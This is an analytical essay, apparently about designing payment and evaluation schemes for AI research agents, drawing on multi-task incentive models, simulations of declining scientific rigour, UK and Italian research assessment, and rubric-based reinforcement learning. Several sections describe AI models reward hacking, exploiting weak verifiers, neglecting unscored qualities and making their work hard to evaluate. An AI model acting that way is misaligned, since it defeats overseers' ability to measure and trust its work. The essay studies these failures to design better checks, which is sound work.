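Measuring a second task raises the total value but halves the effort spent on the task that is still unmeasured. A sponsor who starts to pay for checking as well as experiments gets a better result overall but worse maintenance. If bad maintenance mostly harms the other groups that use the code, the sponsor may not notice.

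Wang and Huang prove that a similar loss occurs whenever the evaluation leaves something out and λ is above zero. They call this reward hacking and conclude that it is an equilibrium, not a bug that developers can fix. They use the term broadly, since the agent in the example neglects some of its work but does not fake a score.

They also define a distortion index, *D*<sub>i</sub>, which is a task's effective weight divided by its true value. A developer could estimate it before releasing an agent by calculating how strongly the evaluator's score responds to each kind of quality and asking experts what each is worth. In the example, the index is 1 for experiments and 0.1 for the other two tasks, which correctly identifies those two as the neglected work.

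Whether a measured task gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the tasks it competes with. Wang and Huang are therefore wrong to claim that it gets too much if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. With an index of exactly 1, experiments get almost three times their ideal share. If the sponsor halves the reward for experiments, their index falls to 0.55, but they still get 94% of the effort. A developer who looked only for indices above 1 would miss the excess effort in both cases.

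### Fixed effort and the agent's own goals

Oddly, measuring nothing works as well as measuring everything in the table, so the model, taken literally, gives no reason to pay for performance. This happens because the agent's total effort is fixed, whether or not it earns anything. Without a reward, its slight concern for the sponsor's goals is enough to divide that effort correctly. Weak rewards work almost as well. If the sponsor measures only experiments but cuts their reward weight from 1 to 0.1, total value rises from 1.19 to 1.65.

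Holmstrom and Milgrom let total effort vary. Their workers do some work for a flat wage and more for a bonus, so an employer has to weigh the extra work against the misdirected work. Wang and Huang justify their fixed budget by arguing that computation is finite at any moment, but an owner can often buy more.

Suppose instead that effort costs 0.5 per unit, in the same units as value, and that the agent exerts as much effort as its effective weights justify. Each unmeasured task now gets 0.01 units of effort however many other tasks the sponsor measures, so rewarding one task doesn't reduce effort on the others. Value minus cost rises from 0.285 with no task measured to 0.69 with one, 1.095 with two and 1.5 with all three. Rewarding one task is now much better than rewarding none, although the unmeasured tasks still get only a hundredth of the optimal effort.

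The remedy depends on whether producing more results leaves less capacity for checks. An agent with a deadline or a limit on the text it can process has something like a fixed budget, so it may cut checks to produce more results. Weaker rewards for results would then help. An owner who rents processors at the market price can buy more capacity, and so faces less of a trade-off. Checks are missing in that case because nobody pays for them, and cutting the reward for results would not bring them back.

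The size of the loss also depends heavily on λ, for which Wang and Huang give no estimate. With one task measured out of three and a fixed budget, total value is 1.63 if λ is 0.5, which is only 6% below the best possible. It falls to 1.19 if λ is 0.9 and to 1.02 if λ is 0.99. They suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. This would miss habits that an agent learned from a flawed score in training and keeps when nobody is scoring it, because its behaviour would be the same in both cases and the estimate of λ would be near zero.

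The term 1 − λ also rests on the generous assumption that any effort not driven by the evaluation serves the sponsor's goals, in exactly the sponsor's proportions. If an agent had no inclination of its own to do maintenance, it would do none unless someone measured it, whatever the value of λ. A developer might also train an agent to be unusually scrupulous about checking, and that agent would keep checking even when doing so did not affect its score.

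Wang and Huang argue that anyone who denies that agents respond to evaluation must also deny that alignment training works. This holds for scores in training, but a model that responds to those scores can still ignore the fees it earns afterwards. When the money goes to a hired agent's owner, the weights describe the owner's decisions, and the owner may give the sponsor's goals much less priority than the model does.

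The value of the work may also not be a simple sum of the three outputs. In the example, which uses a sum, an agent that nearly abandons checking and maintenance still delivers 69% of the best possible value. If value were the product of the outputs, the same division of effort would deliver 5%. The value of research is often closer to a product, because an unchecked result with a serious error may be worth nothing. An agent that cared at all about such a product would protect the neglected tasks better, but caring a little might not be enough. Overlap between tasks reduces the loss but does not remove it. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can improve measured and unmeasured qualities together.

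### Evaluation coverage as tools multiply

Agents use tools such as search engines, code interpreters and databases. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that some pairs of tools add another because the agent must pass one tool's output correctly to the other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If a fifth of pairs interact and the evaluator can run only one check per tool, an agent with 10 tools has 19 dimensions, and the evaluation covers 53% of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090 dimensions, and coverage falls to 9%. They prove that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

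The proof is sound, but it gives every dimension equal weight. Most interactions between 100 tools may hardly matter, and an evaluator would check the important ones first. Wang and Huang's conclusion that the distortion grows without limit does not follow. Suppose the earlier example had a very large number of equal tasks. Measuring 9% of them would yield 57% of the best possible value, but measuring 0.1% would yield 96%, because extra effort on the few rewarded tasks soon stops being useful. In practice, a sponsor would probably put a larger reward on the few tasks it could measure, which would bring the distortion back.

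They also consider an evaluator that gives the whole job one score, and argue that one number can control only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. This confuses the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect them. In the example, a single score equal to the sum of the three outputs would lead the agent to divide its effort perfectly. The difficulty is finding a judge who can see all three outputs. A judge who reads only the final report can't see whether the code is in good order.

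Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but they propose one: giving the same model more and more tools to see whether its work gets worse on the qualities that nobody scores. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that above some level of ability an agent gains more by making its work hard to evaluate than by doing it better. An agent's work could also become hard to evaluate without the agent intending it, since longer and more complicated work is harder to check.

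In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a similar worry about coverage through a different economic argument. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, but human time limits how far the cost of verification can fall. This leaves a growing class of work that is cheap to produce but too expensive to check, and firms profit by using it unchecked. The argument does not depend on the number of tools, but it holds only if verification remains a human job. Catalini and colleagues reject AI checkers as a solution because these may share the blind spots of the systems they check. The argument is weakest where software can check a result completely, as with formal proofs, which Wang and Huang also treat as an exception.

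### Selection without intent

Measured work can crowd out other work even if nobody decides to neglect anything. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, and a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false one is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Careful laboratories therefore make fewer mistakes, but they also complete fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish only positive results, except for replications. With power fixed at 0.8, these rules imply the following:

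| Effort | Studies per round | False hypotheses confirmed | Papers per round | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, 0.08 per round against 0.05, but nobody can tell them from its false ones.

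After each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten and copies the one with the most accumulated credit, sometimes with a small random change in its methods. All the laboratories start with an effort of 75, but over a million rounds effort falls and false findings come to dominate the literature.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model under favorable conditions. Journals published every replication, a replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the decline, because some careless laboratories were not caught and those were the ones that others copied.

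In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error that affected part of that analysis. In the original program, a laboratory's inherited tendency to replicate had no effect on what it did. With the error fixed, replication grew until it made up nearly all research, after about 730,000 rounds, and then declined. Replication grew because, at the start, a careful laboratory gets a publishable result from only one new study in eight, whereas every replication earns half a credit. But replications earn that half credit however badly a laboratory does them, so selection favoured careless laboratories. Once effort had fallen far enough, more than half of new studies gave a positive result, so new studies earned more than replications. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed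 the error in a correction, and their main conclusion stands. The corrected result suggests that paying AI agents a fixed fee per check could also favour careless work.

Some evidence suggests that real science works this way. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals from statisticians. Selection would explain why the appeals failed, but so would the cost of recruiting more subjects.

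An operator who likes an AI agent's score can copy its parameters, instructions and tools exactly, within minutes and as many times as the budget allows. Laboratories are copied only in a loose sense, because students learn only some of a supervisor's habits and take decades to found laboratories of their own. A careless shortcut that happens to score well can therefore take over a population of agents much faster than a research community.

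Exact copying also gives operators of AI agents advantages that scientific fields lack. Copies don't vary, so selection can only act on differences that operators introduce, such as new instructions or models. Operators can also keep old versions and restore an earlier checker if they discover the problem in time, whereas a field that has lost its careful laboratories has to train new ones.

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) shows that careful work can survive when effort also helps a laboratory choose better hypotheses. In its model, one hypothesis in a hundred is true with minimal effort, and one in four with maximum effort. Two outcomes are then stable. Laboratories can still collapse into confirming everything, but a community of careful laboratories can also sustain itself. In that community, a laboratory that cuts its effort slightly publishes less,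 because it tests more false hypotheses and is still careful enough to reject most of them. When the simulation instead gave every laboratory hypotheses with a one-in-four chance of being true, regardless of effort, standards still collapsed.

Without replication, the good outcome requires that a careful laboratory be able to reduce its false-positive rate to about 8%. Better theory or a replication rate of just 1% would allow a higher false-positive rate. It also matters that the same laboratory chooses and tests its hypotheses, so that carelessness reduces the number of papers it publishes. Splitting these tasks between a proposer and an experimenter, as the multi-task model might recommend, would weaken this protection if a careless experimenter still received good hypotheses from someone else.

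### Authors and reviewers who adapt to each other

In these simulations, the standards for publication stay the same while laboratories change. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a model in which reviewers adapt too. Authors, who may be people or AI systems, choose between research designed to be accepted and exploratory research that is less certain to be recognized. Reviewers choose between checking claims carefully and relying on easy-to-check signs of quality, such as polish, which the paper calls proxy review. Each group gradually shifts toward whichever option brings it greater rewards.

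Let *x* be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs. Two equations give the advantage of the easier option:

- for authors: α + β*y*
- for reviewers: γ + κ*x*

When β is positive, proxy review makes acceptance-oriented work more profitable. When κ is positive, acceptance-oriented work makes proxy review more attractive, for example because cheap papers increase the reviewers' workload. Experiments have found weaknesses in AI reviewers that make a positive β plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not estimate any of the four numbers. The values they use are illustrative. An accepted paper is worth 1, acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. An author's expected profit is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

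| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

The advantage of acceptance-oriented work is therefore −0.1 + 0.4*y*, where *y* is the share of reviews that rely on proxies. It ranges from −0.1 if all reviews are careful to 0.3 if none are, and it is positive when more than a quarter of reviews rely on proxies. For reviewers, the assumed advantage of proxy review is −0.2 + 0.4*x*, where *x* is the share of authors who aim for acceptance. It is positive when more than half of authors do so.

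Two outcomes are stable. In one, all authors explore and all reviewers check, and in the other nobody does either. If the share of authors who explore and the share of reviewers who check are both below their thresholds, both fall to zero, and if both are above, both rise to one. When only one share is above its threshold, the shares at first move in opposite directions, and the result depends on where they started and how fast each group adapts. The boundary between the two outcomes slopes downward, so the more authors aim for acceptance, the less proxy review the community can tolerate. When 40% of authors aim for acceptance, for instance, the boundary is at about 34% proxy review, so a community with 40% of each ends up with nobody exploring or checking. If reviewers adapt four times as fast, the boundary rises to just under 45%, and the same community recovers.

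In both outcomes, 65% of submissions are accepted, so counting papers would not distinguish them. The scientific value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the careless one. This difference comes from assuming that an accepted paper is worth 1 if it is exploratory and 0.6 if it is acceptance-oriented. If accepted acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead, the careless outcome would be better, at 0.78, but everyone would behave the same way.

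Partial reform can fail because careless authors and careless reviewers each give the other a reason to stay careless. Suppose the careless outcome has taken hold, and an institution sends half of all submissions to careful auditors whom it pays separately. Acceptance-oriented work still has an advantage of 0.1, so authors don't change. Adding a reward of 0.1 for careful reviewing instead also leaves proxy review ahead by 0.1. The careless outcome remains stable even with both measures, although together they would help some communities recover if carelessness had not spread as far. To guarantee recovery, the institution must audit more than 75% of submissions or reward careful reviewers with more than 0.2.

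The support can be temporary. If both shares start at 80%, a reward of 0.3 moves the community across the boundary after 43 units of model time, and the community then recovers without help. If the reward stops sooner, the old habits return. These units do not correspond to months or years, so a funder can't use the model to decide how long to pay.

Liu and colleagues also found changes that leave only one of the two outcomes. If acceptance-oriented authors can produce two papers in the time an explorer takes to produce one, they earn 0.70 under careful review against the explorer's 0.45. The careful outcome then disappears, even though the reviewing itself is no worse. This may be the most relevant case for AI agents, which can often produce extra papers with little extra effort. But if authors' choices don't affect reviewers' incentives, both starting points that Liu and colleagues tested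 lead to careful review. A group of agents could approximate this by giving its checker a budget that grows with the number of results to check.

An operator could measure these effects more easily than a scientific field could. It could send the same results to a careful checker and a cursory one to see how much each favours polished work, which determines β. It could also roughly estimate κ by varying the number and kind of results a checker receives and recording how thoroughly the checker examines each one.

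## Whether several indicators together do better than one

The Leiden Manifesto recommends using several indicators because a single one invites gaming. An average of several may also be closer to the truth than any one of them, because each indicator is wrong in its own way.

Averaging several indicators helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose each of *k* indicators equals a paper's true quality plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*. With five indicators, this variance is 0.2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.68 if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, no number of indicators can bring it below 0.6. Citation counts, the h-index and the impact factor are all calculated from the same citations, so their errors are probably closely related. Rerunning the experiment would add more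 information than counting citations in another way.

### Metrics and peer review in Britain

Every few years, expert panels in the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) grade universities' research from one star to four stars. HEFCE's *The Metric Tide* (2015), a statistical report by England's university funding council at the time, compared the grades of 149,670 papers and other outputs from the 2014 exercise with 15 metrics. The rank correlations were low:

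| Metric | Correlation with grade |
|---|---|
| Citation-based rank of the journal | 0.34 |
| Citations relative to the field | 0.28 |
| Google Scholar citations | 0.27 |
| Citation count | 0.25 |
| Readers on Mendeley, a reference manager | 0.17 |
| Tweets | 0.09 |

A journal metric, the kind that DORA recommends committees stop using, did best. Good journals may select good papers, but the journal's name may also have influenced reviewers.

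Citations predicted grades better for older papers, with a correlation of 0.38 for those from 2008 and 0.15 for those from 2013. Agreement was closest in clinical medicine. Even there, a quarter of the 2008 papers whose citation rank predicted four stars had received a lower grade, and citation rank missed more than a third of the four-star papers. In classics, only 17% of outputs had the digital identifier needed to look up their metrics.

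Peer review is also an imperfect standard. In four fields, including psychology and computer science, women were less likely to receive four stars than men whose papers had the same metric values. Reviewers may have been biased, or the metrics may have missed a real difference between the papers, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

*Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2022) tested a much larger set of indicators by training a program on 1,000 inputs drawn from publication data. The training set was half of the articles in each field, from 84,966 submitted to the 2021 REF. In the best field, the program predicted the correct grade on a three-level scale for 72% of articles. It did clearly better than a simple baseline in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. It did little or no better in mathematics, engineering, the arts and most social sciences,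 where even 1,000 indicators did not make up for the information missing from publication data. Accuracy rose when only the highest-confidence predictions were used, but this left many articles without a grade.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK REF*, objected that the REF exists to judge institutions and that errors about single papers can cancel out across a department. They compared each department's share of four-star outputs with its share of papers among the 10% most cited in their field. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in economics, chemistry, clinical medicine and public health. Switching physics from peer review to citations would typically have changed a department's share of four-star work by about 3 percentage points and its funding by 12%. They also modelled reviewers' disagreements and estimated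 that repeating the peer review with different experts would change funding by 10–15% in many fields. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody had repeated the REF.

Some studies report even higher correlations because they compare totals, and large departments have higher totals whichever measure is used. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 for departments' total numbers of top papers but only 0.39 for the share of their papers that were top papers. Even in physics, using citations could change an individual department's results a lot. Oxford would have had 22% fewer four-star papers than the reviewers gave it, and Aberystwyth more than three times as many.

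Errors cancel only if they go in both directions. If a department specialises in useful work that attracts few citations, citation counts will undervalue it however many of its papers are included. The same problem applies to an agent that only checks results, so a metric that worked well for whole groups of agents could still consistently underpay their checkers.

### The Italian dispute

Italy's evaluation agency, ANVUR, used an algorithm to grade most science papers. The algorithm combined a paper's citations with a measure of its journal, and if the two conflicted, the paper went to reviewers. To justify mixing the two methods, the agency used both to grade random samples of about 10% of the articles in two assessments. It measured agreement with the weighted kappa:

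κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The agency called the agreement in its first experiment "more than adequate". Baccini (2015) replied in *Do they agree?* that the agreement was unacceptable, poor or at most fair by the usual guidelines.

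The agency later released the raw data, which Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, reanalysed:

| Comparison | Papers from 2004–2010 | Papers from 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and review panel | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The same, giving no credit for papers without both grades | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| First reviewer and second reviewer | 0.27 | 0.24 |

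The agency left out papers that the algorithm did not grade, which raised the apparent agreement. Without those papers, the algorithm agrees with the panel slightly better than the two reviewers agree with each other. If they count as disagreements, it does slightly worse. The first comparison also favours the algorithm because the panel's grade draws on both reviewers and should be more reliable than either one. These results are a good argument against pricing a single paper by algorithm, and nearly as good an argument against pricing it by one expert's opinion.

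In the first experiment, the agency left out 1,602 papers whose two indicators conflicted, about a sixth of the sample. Reviewers agreed with each other less on these papers (0.19) than on the rest (0.28), so a conflict between the indicators helped to identify papers that experts also found hard to judge. A sponsor of AI agents could pay automatically when its indicators agree and ask a person to review the work when they conflict.

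### Agreement before and after payment

In the 2014 REF, funding depended mainly on reviewers' grades. Traag and Waltman estimated that a four-star publication brought its university about £10,000 a year. If that money had depended on citations, universities would have had a strong reason to collect them, as Italian scientists did when citations began to count toward promotion. A correlation from before such a change is weak evidence of how well citations would track quality afterwards. Traag and Waltman make a similar point and do not recommend replacing peer review in the REF. They also note that panels in some fields consulted citation data and that other reviewers may have done so informally, so some of the agreement between citations and grades may come from reviewers who followed the metrics.

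Several indicators are harder to game than one only if each is reasonably hard to game. Suppose a score adds up citations, successful reruns and tweets, and ten extra points cost $1,000 through citations, $5,000 through reruns and $20 through tweets. Anyone who wants ten more points will buy tweets. Including tweets makes the score much easier to manipulate, even if tweets contained some information about quality before anyone paid for them. HEFCE warned that separating genuine tweets from publicity would take a lot of work, if it was possible at all.

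### Dashboards and composite scores

An indicator dashboard shows several indicators side by side for a judge to weigh. A composite score adds them up with fixed weights, which set how much of one indicator makes up for a lack of another. A judge using a dashboard can see when none of an agent's many results has been rerun successfully, which the number of results may hide in a composite score.

A dashboard can become a composite when it is used to divide money. REF panels report how much of a department's work earned each grade, and the funder's formula then counts a four-star output as four times a three-star one and gives nothing for lower grades. REF 2029 (2026) says that the results "inform" the allocation of around £2 billion a year, but Mackenzie (2026) argues in *Stars to Pounds* that the formula sets a price. He calculates that a four-star output was worth £11,236 in medicine and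 the life sciences, and £13,152 in the physical sciences and engineering. A sponsor who consults a dashboard before dividing $10,000 faces the same problem, although a human judge can change the weights when a case is unusual.

Composite scores also depend on honest data. The magazine *US News & World Report* ranks American universities by a weighted total of many indicators, and the universities supply much of the data. In the ranking published in September 2021, Columbia University tied for second place. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia, disputed several of the university's figures after comparing them with public records. Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In September 2022 it admitted using outdated or incorrect methods and revised the figure to 57%. That month the magazine ranked it 18th, partly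 using data from other sources.

Using many indicators did not protect the ranking, because the same university supplied several of the doubtful figures. But the magazine had published its indicators, which helped Thaddeus find the errors. Paying agents based on their own reports of tests run, errors found and code reused would have the same weakness, so a payment scheme should take those figures from its own logs.

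Some newer indicators are designed to detect misconduct. The Research Integrity Risk Index, which Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut introduced in 2025, combines three measures: a university's retracted articles per 1,000 published, its share of articles in journals that major databases later removed, and its share of citations that come from the university itself. The index converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results. Two Iraqi universities both score 0.666. One had no retractions, but 23% of the citations to its work were its own. The other had 22 retractions per 1,000 articles but only 4% self-citation. Both reached the maximum for removed journals. Seeing the three separate numbers would lead an investigator to look into quite different things at the two universities, but seeing only the average would not.

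Meho presents the index as a diagnostic tool, and universities could respond to it well, for instance by avoiding bad journals. But they could also game it, reducing retractions by discouraging staff from reporting errors and self-citation by trading citations with a partner. Egypt's Supreme Council of Universities has already published a report that presents the index as an early-warning system and makes recommendations to universities. If funding depended on the index, universities would have a stronger incentive to hide errors. Fining an AI agent for every result it withdraws would create the same incentive, so a sponsor should fine agents less for errors they report themselves than for errors others find.

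### Rules for evaluators, and hidden weights

Reformers have written several sets of rules for using indicators. In its 2024 guidance, DORA asks evaluators to be clear, transparent, specific, contextual and fair. They should explain why they chose an indicator, disclose how they calculate it and use it only for the property it measures. In the main report of the Metric Tide review, Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues (2015) give much the same advice as the Leiden Manifesto.

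The SCOPE framework, from an international network of research managers, is more of a procedure. Evaluators start with what they value, consider the context, and only then compare ways to measure it. Before using a method, they ask how people might game it, whom it might disadvantage and whether it is worth the resources it takes. Afterwards, they evaluate the evaluation. SCOPE also asks them to evaluate only where necessary and to design the evaluation with the people being evaluated. These rules are sensible, but they rest mostly on experience and judgement, and following them does not guarantee that a metric will stay reliable once agents are paid by it.

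Most of these rules favour openness, but economists have also studied the advantages of secrecy. Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), model a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the employer announces how much weight each task carries in pay, the worker can concentrate on whichever task pays best for the effort. In one alternative they study, the employer chooses at random between two sets of weights and reveals the choice only after the work is done.

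Suppose an agent's owner has 100 hours to divide between experiments and checks. After the work is done, a coin toss decides which task earns $100 an hour, and the other earns nothing. Spending every hour on experiments yields either $10,000 or nothing. Spending 50 hours on each yields $5,000 for certain. Both choices average $5,000, so an owner who dislikes risk will split the hours evenly, even if experiments are slightly easier. An owner who is indifferent to risk will do only experiments in that case.

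Ederer and his co-authors find that hiding the weights leads the worker to balance effort more evenly but exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay for. Secrecy is most attractive when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one to the other.

This is hard to apply to AI agents because their owners may face little risk. If an owner has a thousand jobs, each with its own coin toss, the luck will almost average out, so the sponsor would have to use one toss for all of that owner's work in a given month. Fixed weights would not stay secret for long, either. If the payment is a weighted sum of three indicators, the owner could calculate all three weights from three payments for sufficiently different scores.

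A sponsor can hide the weights and still give reformers much of what they want from transparency. It could publish the indicators, the data, and the possible sets of weights with their probabilities, and deposit the chosen set with a third party before work begins. Everyone could verify their payment afterwards. Hiding the indicators too would be harder to defend, since nobody could correct errors in data they did not know the sponsor was using. Even when only the weights are hidden, honest workers lose information about what the sponsor values most.

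### Training AI models on many criteria

Developers face similar choices when they train language models to write answers that no program can mark right or wrong. One older remedy for reward hacking was to combine several reward models, which predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that these ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not end it, because the reward models made some of the same mistakes.

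Many developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular question. Another model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria met. A rubric score therefore combines several indicators, often many. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and science questions with about 26 criteria each. In each subject, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. Three stronger models formed an independent panel. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both.

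At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A stronger verifier therefore greatly reduced this kind of reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

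The panel then compared answers from before and after training in medicine, where the strong verifier had set the rewards. With the rubric in front of them, the panel's models preferred the trained model's answers to 86% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to 78%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale show what had changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
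|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model had improved on what the rubric covered but become worse at much of what it left out. This matches the multi-task model, which predicts that rewarding more tasks can further reduce effort on those still unrewarded. Rubric criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90% of the weight, while those that penalised errors or unwanted material carried 9%. It is much harder to list every way an answer could go wrong than to list what a good one should contain.

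In these experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not alter the rubrics to test their explanation. The panel consisted of AI models, which might simply dislike long answers. But a separate count showed that incorrect claims also increased, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The strong verifier still cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science.

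Points from easy criteria can make up for failing a critical one. Suppose a rubric gives a research report 4 points if its main result survives a rerun, and 2 points each for a clear summary, a chart, a list of limitations and a link to the data. A report whose result fails the rerun can still get 8 points out of 12, the same as a report whose result survives but that has only two of the other features. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this weakness of weighted sums and an alternative in which a whole group of criteria must be met to earn the reward. If the other features counted only when the result survived, the failed report would get nothing. But a report with one small fault could also get nothing, which would give the model less information about how to improve.

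Other researchers change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Both could help with omissions like those Mahmoud and colleagues found, but only if the system revising the rubric can recognise the omissions.

The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model does not keep optimising the same list. This resembles hidden weights, but the explanation that Ederer and his co-authors give for hidden weights cannot apply here. If the criteria have equal weights, the average score over random selections equals the score on the full list, and standard training maximises the average reward without any aversion to risk. Any benefit must come from how the changing scores affect learning.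 The method also does not add criteria that were missing from the original list.

*Rubric Dropout* also describes a way to monitor reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the judge used in training. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. A sponsor who pays agents according to a cheap evaluation could similarly have a better judge regrade a sample each month, although the better judge may also miss some flaws.

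### The cost of expert judgement

Expert review is the main alternative to metrics, and it is expensive. The 2021 REF cost £471 million, according to *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*, an announcement by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder. The funding bodies spent £17 million and panel members' time cost £24 million. Preparing submissions cost universities the other £430 million, or 91%. Times Higher Education reported that universities spent about £6,000 per researcher submitted, up from £4,000 in 2014.

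The panels assessed 185,594 outputs and did other work too, so their time cost at most about £130 per output. Replacing them with metrics would therefore save little unless universities also spent less on choosing and presenting their best work. Universities might not spend less, because they could still gain money by choosing papers that scored well. A sponsor of AI agents could avoid much of the cost of selection and presentation by randomly sampling results from its own records, which would leave the agents nothing to select or polish.

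The REF's total cost was 3–4% of the funding that depended on it. At that rate, a sponsor with $10,000 to distribute would spend $300 to $400 on evaluation, enough for perhaps a few hours of an expert's time. The REF also spreads its cost over several years of funding, while a sponsor who pays agents every month would have to buy new judgements each time.

AI reviewers could make this much cheaper, but the REF's organisers are cautious. The final rules for the 2029 exercise, published in November 2026, keep expert panels. In Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), an official at Research England, one of the funding bodies, warned that making AI tools socially acceptable in the next REF would be "a large challenge". Sponsors of AI agents are freer to experiment, but they would still have to trade cost against quality. Mahmoud and colleagues note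 that their strong verifier cost substantially more to run than the weak one, which is partly why developers often choose weak verifiers.

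## Trials of ways to recognise work that resists measurement

Indicators and expert panels can reward only visible work, so funders and journals have also changed what they ask applicants to show and when they commit to a decision. Researchers have measured how the research itself changed under only two of the six protections below, and no one randomly assigned either to working scientists.

| Protection | How it works | What researchers have measured |
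|---|---|---|
| Registered reports | A journal accepts a study before the results exist | The work: negative findings and rated quality |
| Failure-tolerant funding | A funder supports a person for years and forgives early failure | The work: papers, citations and changes of topic |
| Partial lotteries | A funder draws winners from proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank | Who applies and wins, and whether applicants accept it |
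| Narrative CVs | Applicants describe their contributions in a structured text | Panels' rankings, and mostly whether people accept it |
| Culture assessment | Panels grade how a university supports its researchers | Whether panels can do it |
| Contributor roles | A paper lists what each author did | Whether authors report their roles consistently |

### Registered reports

A journal that offers registered reports sends the question, methods and planned analysis to referees before the authors collect data. If the referees approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. A negative result therefore earns them the same publication as a positive one. *Cortex*, a neuroscience journal, introduced the format in 2013, and hundreds of other journals have since adopted it.

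*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers confirmed their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the registered reports only 44%. Replications can't explain most of this gap. Researchers often replicate a finding because they doubt it, and 41 of the registered reports were replications, but the other 30 still confirmed their hypothesis only half the time. Part of the gap may remain a matter of which studies people register, since researchers might prefer the format for ideas they think are unlikely to be confirmed.

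Soderberg and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers rate the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers on 19 criteria. On a scale from −4 to +4, the registered reports scored about one point higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis. They were statistically indistinguishable from the other papers on novelty and creativity, which offers some reassurance to those who fear that the format produces dull research. However, careful scientists may be more likely to choose the format, and only a trial that assigned it at random could remove that bias.

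The main drawback is delay, because authors must wait for reviewers before they start. The format also suits studies with a clear hypothesis much better than open-ended exploration.

For AI agents, the equivalent would be to agree a price for a test before anyone knows the result. The sponsor in the earlier example could pay the experimenter equally for testing each of the twelve changes to the training procedure, including the eleven that did nothing. An agent could cheat by running a test first and registering it only once it knew the result. Journals have trouble detecting this, but a sponsor that supplies the processors can check its own logs for earlier runs. The sponsor would still need someone to judge whether the tests were worth running, since an agent could otherwise register any number of pointless ones.

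### Funding that tolerates early failure

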